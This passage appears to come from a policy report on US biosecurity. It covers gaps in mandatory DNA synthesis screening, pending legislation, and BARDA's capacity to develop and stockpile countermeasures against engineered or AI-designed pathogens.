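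The most serious criticism is that the policy, like the 2024 Framework, doesn't cover private buyers. The White House asked agencies to implement it in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but NTI points out that the policy has no means of enforcing this.

Defenders of the approach can reply that funded laboratories are important customers, and that a supplier might find it simpler to screen everyone than to run two systems. Kevin Esvelt, a biosecurity researcher at MIT, hopes companies will screen all customers, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the journal *Science*. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign companies may also adopt American standards to keep access to the US market.

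This argument holds for suppliers that want federally funded customers. A supplier that sells only to private buyers has little reason to pay for screening and can charge less than competitors that screen. Someone trying to avoid scrutiny would look for such a supplier.

Esvelt also worries that, because the threshold is 50 nucleotides, an attacker could buy many shorter pieces from different companies and join them. Joining them takes work and skill, so the threshold should stop some unskilled buyers, but it would do less against a trained biologist. Direct reports from screeners to the FBI could help investigators connect suspicious purchases from several companies, but only if a screener sees and flags them. The data-sharing system proposed in the AI Action Plan might help more.

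Benchtop synthesizers raise a similar problem. Gronvall told *Science* that the new controls apply only to new machines, while many older ones are already in laboratories. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buybacks but doesn't require them. The gap should shrink as laboratories replace old equipment, though an owner who wants to avoid screening has a reason to keep using an old machine.

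NIST's duties are also "subject to the availability of funding", and Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, said it was uncertain whether the agency would get enough money to do a lot of work quickly. Esvelt expects biosafety staff at research institutions to have much more work as well. Endy still called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress.

NIST already runs a program on the subject, described in its *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*. In its comments on EO 14292, EBRC (2025), a consortium of engineering biologists, reported that NIST's test data had proved effective and that industry generally supported the pass and fail marks, but it still asked the government to fund NIST for the work. If Congress doesn't provide the money, the system could stall, because suppliers can't use verified screeners until NIST has verified some.

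NIST's tests will also have to cover AI-designed sequences, which existing screening tools can miss. NIST will have to keep updating the tests as the AI models that design these sequences improve, which makes steady funding more important. The Congressional Research Service notes that the policy puts the burden of compliance on suppliers and their customers, and not necessarily on the developers of those models.

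Gronvall's broader objection is that people can alter DNA in many ways without ordering it from scratch. She considers screening necessary but one tool among many, and wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help whether an outbreak was natural or deliberate. ASPR does have a leading role in both areas.

### Bills to cover private buyers

Only Congress can make screening of DNA orders mandatory across the whole market. In June 2026, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined Nobel laureates, security experts and leaders of American DNA manufacturers in signing an open letter asking Congress to do so, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The support is impressively broad, but some signatories have commercial interests at stake. A legal requirement would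 stop careful DNA manufacturers from losing business to careless ones, and AI companies would bear little of the cost.

Two bipartisan bills would extend gene synthesis screening beyond federally funded buyers. The Senate bill, S. 3741, appears to be the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which Senator Tom Cotton (R-AR) introduced with Senator Amy Klobuchar (D-MN). It would require every supplier that sells to US customers to screen and would set up audits and adversarial tests, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. It would also order a review of biosecurity powers across the government, which might clarify ASPR's role.

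The House bill, H.R. 10197, dates from August 31, 2026, and is with the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Both bills will expire in early January 2027 if Congress doesn't pass them. NTI seems to expect this, because it wants the sponsors to merge the bills and aim for enactment early in the next Congress.

A law would be harder to reverse than the NASS policy, which a future president could rewrite. It could also be harder to update, and Hopkins warns of regulatory capture, in which regulated companies shape the rules to suit themselves. NTI's proposal addresses the updating problem by having the Commerce Department write the detailed rules within a year and review them every two years. NIST would test screeners, including against AI-designed sequences. If Congress follows that model, Commerce would hold the legal authority over screening,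 and ASPR would have an even smaller role than it has now.

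## Can BARDA's programs meet a threat designed with AI?

BARDA is better prepared for a known pathogen that AI helps someone produce than for a new one that AI helps someone design. It has products for several known pathogens, but most of its work on new ones is at an early stage, and its current budget includes no money to buy any resulting products.

### From a threat finding to the stockpile

A countermeasure against a deliberate biological threat normally reaches the stockpile in five steps:

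1. The Department of Homeland Security, working with the intelligence agencies, issues a "material threat determination" for an agent. ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026) names ten biological agents and toxins on this list, including anthrax, smallpox, plague, botulinum toxin and the Ebola and Marburg viruses.
2. PHEMCE, the interagency body for countermeasures, makes the most dangerous agents its priorities. ASPR consults it and sets a requirement, which states what kind of product the country needs and how much of it.
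3. BARDA signs a development contract with a company, often for a candidate that NIH supported earlier. The contract can cover late clinical trials, the application to the FDA and larger-scale manufacturing.
4. Project BioShield buys the product. The law restricts this fund to agents with a material threat determination, so a product that works only against an unlisted agent can't take this step.
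5. After FDA approval, the Strategic National Stockpile can take over the purchases from its own annual budget. It also has to replace doses as they expire.

The last step, moving products from BioShield to the stockpile, is becoming a bottleneck. In its previous multiyear budget, ASPR expected thirteen products to make this move by fiscal 2027. It now expects up to thirteen by fiscal 2029, and only two had moved by the end of fiscal 2025. ASPR estimates that restocking BioShield products will cost $142 million in fiscal 2026 and $947 million in fiscal 2029, which is nearly as much as the stockpile's whole budget today. The accompanying text gives a much lower five-year total, $854 million, and doesn't explain the difference. Without this money, the government may lose products that have no commercial market, along with what it spent to develop them.

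### An engineered virus on no list

Suppose hospitals in several cities start admitting patients with severe pneumonia, and sequencing shows that the cause is an engineered virus. It belongs to a known family, but it has no material threat determination, and no licensed vaccine or drug works against it.

The normal path from first human trial to stockpile budget would be far too slow. Ervebo, the vaccine against the Zaire species of Ebola, entered human trials in 2014, when the virus was already causing an epidemic in West Africa. The FDA approved it in December 2019, and ASPR expects the stockpile to take over buying it in fiscal 2027, about twelve years after trials began.

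The government would therefore use the emergency route, which doesn't depend on the list. Once the health secretary declares that the situation justifies it, the FDA can authorize products it hasn't fully approved. COVID-19 is the best guide to how long this takes. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and the FDA authorized the first vaccine eleven months later. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues point out that designing the vaccine candidates took only days, while production for the whole country lagged by a year.

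Treatments might arrive sooner if hospitals tested existing drugs quickly. Britain's RECOVERY trial, which showed that a cheap steroid helped COVID-19 patients, took a median of eight days to get approval to enroll people. In the United States, less than 1% of hospitalized patients were in randomized trials at the peak of the crisis.

Funding could cause a further delay. BARDA supports work on emerging diseases only if it also helps counter a listed threat or pandemic influenza, or builds a general capability, and ASPR says current funding doesn't allow it to buy products for those diseases. Homeland Security could issue a determination during the crisis, which would make Project BioShield funds available. But BioShield's $850 million for 2026 comes to less than $3 per American, so Congress would almost certainly have to pass emergency funding, as it did in 2020.

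On this timetable, the country would rely on hospital care, older drugs and protective equipment for most of a year. HHS aims to produce finished influenza vaccine within 12 weeks of a pandemic declaration, and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international vaccine funder, aims to have a vaccine for a new pathogen in about 100 days. Nobody has met either goal in a pandemic. COVID-19 was a fairly favorable case because scientists had already studied related coronaviruses for years. A vaccine for a virus from a less familiar family could take longer.

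### The argument over the list

Jacob Swett and Aman Patel of Blueprint Biosecurity, a nonprofit that promotes new defenses against pandemics, argue against the list in rebuilding.tech's *Modernizing Civilian Defenses Against Biological Threats*. They say Homeland Security has been slow to add threats to it, so hundreds of millions of dollars a year stay committed to agents that future attackers may not choose. They also criticize the "one bug, one drug" approach, in which each agent needs its own product and each product takes years to develop.

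Swett and Patel mainly propose that Congress drop the rule that ties BioShield to material threats. They also want ASPR to survey defenses that work against almost any airborne pathogen, such as better respirators, air filtration and far-UVC, a type of ultraviolet light that can inactivate microbes in occupied rooms. They say the government's advanced development programs don't cover these technologies. Their organization works on such technologies, so they have an interest in the outcome, but the basic logic is sound. A respirator doesn't need to match the pathogen, so it could protect people during the months before a vaccine exists.

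There is also a reasonable case for limiting BioShield to threats on the list. It buys smallpox and anthrax drugs, which have almost no other market. If officials could spend the fund on anything, they might drain it during the next natural outbreak and leave the country exposed to agents that terrorists have used. Protection against those agents would also matter more if AI mainly helps more people attempt known attacks.

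So the dispute depends largely on which kind of attack is more likely, and nobody can estimate that with much confidence. Congress could hedge by reserving most BioShield money for listed agents and allowing a fixed share to go to products that work against many agents.

Listing an agent doesn't guarantee a product. Ebola has a determination, but the FDA has approved vaccines and treatments only for the Zaire species. In July 2026, ASPR planned to start developing products against another species, Bundibugyo, "as needed" during an outbreak already under way. An engineered version of a listed virus might also fall outside the government's defenses, as this natural relative did. ASPR already has a similar concern about smallpox, and wants BARDA to support another treatment in case the virus becomes resistant to the current drugs.

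### What the money is for

ASPR would probably reply to the critics that planning has already moved beyond the list. PHEMCE now groups its emerging threats by viral family, and ASPR reports that emerging diseases and products for multiple threats make up about 65% of the agencies' five-year estimate of $66.9 billion. But that share includes much work on influenza and bacteria.

| Portfolio | Estimated five-year need, $ billion | Likely value against a new engineered virus |
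|---|---|---|
| Threat-agnostic and multi-threat | 22.5 | High, if the products work |
| Pandemic influenza | 15.7 | Moderate; some factories and vaccine methods could switch to another virus |
| Broad-spectrum antimicrobials | 4.5 | Low; they mostly treat bacteria and fungi |
| Filoviruses (Ebola, Marburg and relatives) | 3.0 | Low, unless the virus is a close relative |
| Smallpox | 2.3 | Low, unless it is a poxvirus |
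| Other priority viral families | 1.4 | High, if it belongs to one of them |
| Anthrax | 1.4 | None |

By this count, about a third of the total is for work that doesn't assume a particular threat. BARDA's main effort of this kind is its Disease X program, which Congress required. The name is a placeholder for an unknown future disease. The program supports products that work against several pathogens, technologies that can quickly be adapted to a new pathogen, and domestic factories. It also includes sequencing-based tests, which could identify a virus nobody had thought to look for.

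These are sensible investments, but the table shows what agencies want, and Congress has provided much less. The agencies estimate that BARDA needs $13.7 billion for fiscal 2027. Three budget lines (BARDA, Project BioShield and pandemic influenza) fund most of its work. The president requested about $1.7 billion for them, down from the roughly $2.2 billion that Congress provided for 2026. ASPR calculated its projected shortfall from the president's 2026 request, which was lower than what Congress provided, so the gap will be somewhat smaller if Congress keeps funding at the 2026 level. It would still be very large, and ASPR acknowledges that appropriations have never covered all of PHEMCE's requirements.

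Even the companies that stand to gain have asked for far less than the full estimate. The Alliance for Biosecurity, an industry coalition, sought $1.4 billion for BARDA's research and development and $1 billion for BioShield in fiscal 2026 (Alliance for Biosecurity, 2025), and recommended the same amounts for 2027. More money might not fix the planning. Prashant Yadav, a countermeasures expert at the Council on Foreign Relations, told CIDRAP that the agencies' budget lacks a cohesive plan of action.

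### Broad-spectrum antivirals and the SMART prize

One way to counter an unknown virus is with a drug that works against its whole family. ASPR admits that such antivirals are "currently under-represented in the pipeline", as are drugs that treat a syndrome, such as severe lung failure, regardless of its cause.

BARDA is trying to fill part of this gap with its SMART Antiviral Prize. In August 2026, ASPR announced nine first-stage winners, which receive $2.5 million each, and added $50 million to the competition, bringing its total to $150 million (ASPR, 2026). Six of the winning teams are working on flaviviruses, the family that includes dengue, Zika and West Nile, and three on togaviruses, which include chikungunya. The next stage offers up to $52.5 million to teams that find promising compounds and gather early evidence for them.

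The prize addresses a real need, since the FDA has approved no broad-spectrum antiviral for these viruses. But it covers only two of the eight viral families on PHEMCE's priority list, and the viruses it targets spread mainly through mosquitoes. Someone who wanted to start a pandemic would more likely choose a virus that spreads through the air. The teams are also just starting drug discovery, so any approved drug is probably many years away.

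### The end of BARDA's mRNA projects

Vaccines that can be developed quickly are the other main answer to an unknown virus, but BARDA has given up some capacity to develop them. On August 5, 2025, it ordered companies to stop work under mRNA vaccine contracts worth nearly half a billion dollars. These vaccines carry genetic instructions that lead the body's cells to make a piece of the virus, and a manufacturer can adapt one to a new virus largely by changing those instructions.

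Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. argued that mRNA vaccines don't protect effectively against upper respiratory infections such as COVID-19 and influenza. He wanted the money to go to vaccine types he considered safer and more likely to remain effective as viruses mutate. An HHS spokeswoman later said BARDA was prioritizing "evidence-based, ethically grounded solutions", according to Scientific American's *The U.S. Military Is Picking Up mRNA Vaccine Research*.

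Critics reply that mRNA vaccines saved millions of lives during the pandemic. Amesh Adalja of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security called the country's biodefense structure "completely derailed". Kennedy is right that the COVID-19 vaccines often failed to stop infections, especially as the virus changed. But that is a weak reason to abandon mRNA technology for emergencies, when it matters most to have a vaccine early and to prevent deaths. Developers can also adapt other types of vaccine to new viruses, though they have not done so faster than with mRNA in a pandemic.

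Military funding allowed some of the work to continue. HDT Bio, a Seattle company, had just begun a human trial of an RNA vaccine against Crimean-Congo hemorrhagic fever, which kills up to 40% of the people it infects. BARDA's notice stopped the trial. Within days, the Pentagon office that had shared the cost told the company to restart, though with less money than the two agencies had pledged. Projects without a military partner did worse. Philip Santangelo of Emory University lost the BARDA money for an inhaled mRNA treatment for influenza and had to look for support outside the government.

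In September 2025, a House committee advanced a spending package that directed BARDA to support mRNA vaccine research. But for now, the government's support for mRNA vaccines, one of its quickest tools, depends heavily on military priorities, which may not include the diseases that threaten civilians.

### What BARDA does with AI

ASPR says BARDA plans to invest in "AI-enabled digital tools" for diagnosis, alongside wearable devices, and in AI that speeds up the development of countermeasures. Its description gives no amounts, companies or results, so it is evidence only of what BARDA intends. BARDA may already pay for AI indirectly, because a company with an ordinary development contract can use AI to choose a molecule or analyze a trial.

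The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense called in July 2026 for investment in AI-assisted diagnostics, countermeasure discovery and response planning. It said that before a crisis begins, the government needs secure access to the best models, curated biological data and people trained in both AI and biology. The commission didn't assign this work to BARDA, but BARDA would be an obvious customer for it.

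AI may help less than these plans suggest if it speeds up only the design of products. Design took days in 2020, while trials and manufacturing took most of the time. BARDA would probably gain more from AI that finds suitable trial patients, predicts which candidate products will fail or helps set up production lines faster.

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose a different role, in which BARDA's innovation division, DRIVe, would run a prize competition for safeguards that prevent or detect the use of AI models to make biological weapons. DRIVe has experience with prizes, including a $50 million competition for new ways to deliver vaccines. But CAISI, the Commerce Department's model-testing center, is more likely to have the expertise to judge AI safeguards, so a joint competition would make more sense than one that BARDA ran alone.

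### NIH money through the Pentagon

A new agreement could change which candidate countermeasures reach BARDA. Around August 2026, NIH agreed to send money to a Pentagon office that would award contracts for countermeasures. NIH director Jay Bhattacharya signed it with Robert Kadlec, who led ASPR during Trump's first term and is now the assistant secretary of war responsible for chemical and biological defense. The Pentagon released the text on September 4, after House Democrats made the deal public.

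Under the Department of War's *Interagency Agreement*, the Pentagon office will pay for research and development of drugs, diagnostics and protective equipment against pandemic influenza, emerging diseases and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The agreement's main list of products does not include vaccines, although the Pentagon may also develop "other medical countermeasures". NIH has the final say on products for civilians, and the Pentagon on products for the military. Either side can leave with 180 days' notice.

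The text doesn't specify an amount. Ars Technica's *NIH to use part of its budget* (2026) cites reporting by *Nature* that the Pentagon wanted up to a third of the $6.6 billion budget of NIH's infectious disease institute, but was told to settle for about 10%. That would be about $660 million a year, close to the $654 million the president requested for BARDA in fiscal 2027, excluding Project BioShield and pandemic influenza.

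In House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *Defense Officials Attempt to Raid NIH Funds* (2026), Rosa DeLauro, the committee's senior Democrat, called the deal a "secretive attempt to siphon research funds away from NIH" and demanded that the administration end it. She noted that the Pentagon already has its own countermeasure programs. According to CIDRAP's *Lawmakers criticize deal that would send NIH funds to Department of Defense*, Bhattacharya replied that all the work would be "100% aligned with our public health mission".

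Donovan (2026) goes further in *Inside the DoW's Raid on NIH Funds*, arguing that the transfers are unconstitutional because Congress gave the money to NIH for a different mission. He is right that the agreement has no spending cap and that its wording could cover all of NIH. His constitutional argument seems less certain, because federal law lets agencies buy services from one another and NIH keeps control of civilian requirements. Much would depend on whether the contracts serve NIH's purposes.

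The agreement might save work that NIH would otherwise drop. Scientific American's *Key NIH research institute told to remove references to 'pandemic preparedness'* reports that in February 2026 officials were already turning the infectious disease institute away from biodefense and pandemic preparedness, and that these areas, together with emerging diseases, took up about a third of its budget. The Pentagon also showed with HDT Bio that it can move quickly.

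BARDA risks losing part of its role. The agreement assigns "advanced development", which is normally BARDA's job, to the Pentagon office, and the agreement's sections on purpose and responsibilities don't mention BARDA. BARDA and the Pentagon could both pay for similar products, or a promising drug could stall because each expected the other to fund it. PHEMCE exists to prevent this, but its multiyear budget doesn't include the Pentagon's countermeasure programs.

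### Reserving factories in advance

Production delayed COVID-19 vaccines more than any other problem, and none of these programs solves it. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues observe that the stockpile holds finished products and BARDA pays for development and purchases, but neither secures factory capacity before a crisis. BARDA does support some domestic manufacturing and wants to fund yearly production runs to test rapid response. They think these programs still lack a standing claim on private companies' laboratories and production lines.

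One proposal would create a National Strategic Bio Readiness Reserve, modeled on the Civil Reserve Air Fleet. Since 1951, airlines in that fleet have promised the military aircraft and crews for emergencies in return for regular government business. The military has activated the fleet three times, most recently for the 2021 evacuation from Afghanistan. In the biological version, companies would commit perhaps 10% of their capacity in exchange for guaranteed contracts and benefits such as faster review of BARDA awards. The reserve would also cover computing power, laboratory testing and clinical trials.

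The comparison with airlines is imperfect because a passenger jet can carry soldiers with little modification, while a factory that makes one drug may need months of changes and inspections before it can make another. The reserve would work best for flexible production lines, including those for mRNA, which makes BARDA's 2025 decision more damaging. The reserve would also need a new law and steady funding through years without an emergency. Even so, it addresses the slowest part of the emergency route, and it would be useful whether the next virus came from an animal, a laboratory accident or someone using an AI model.
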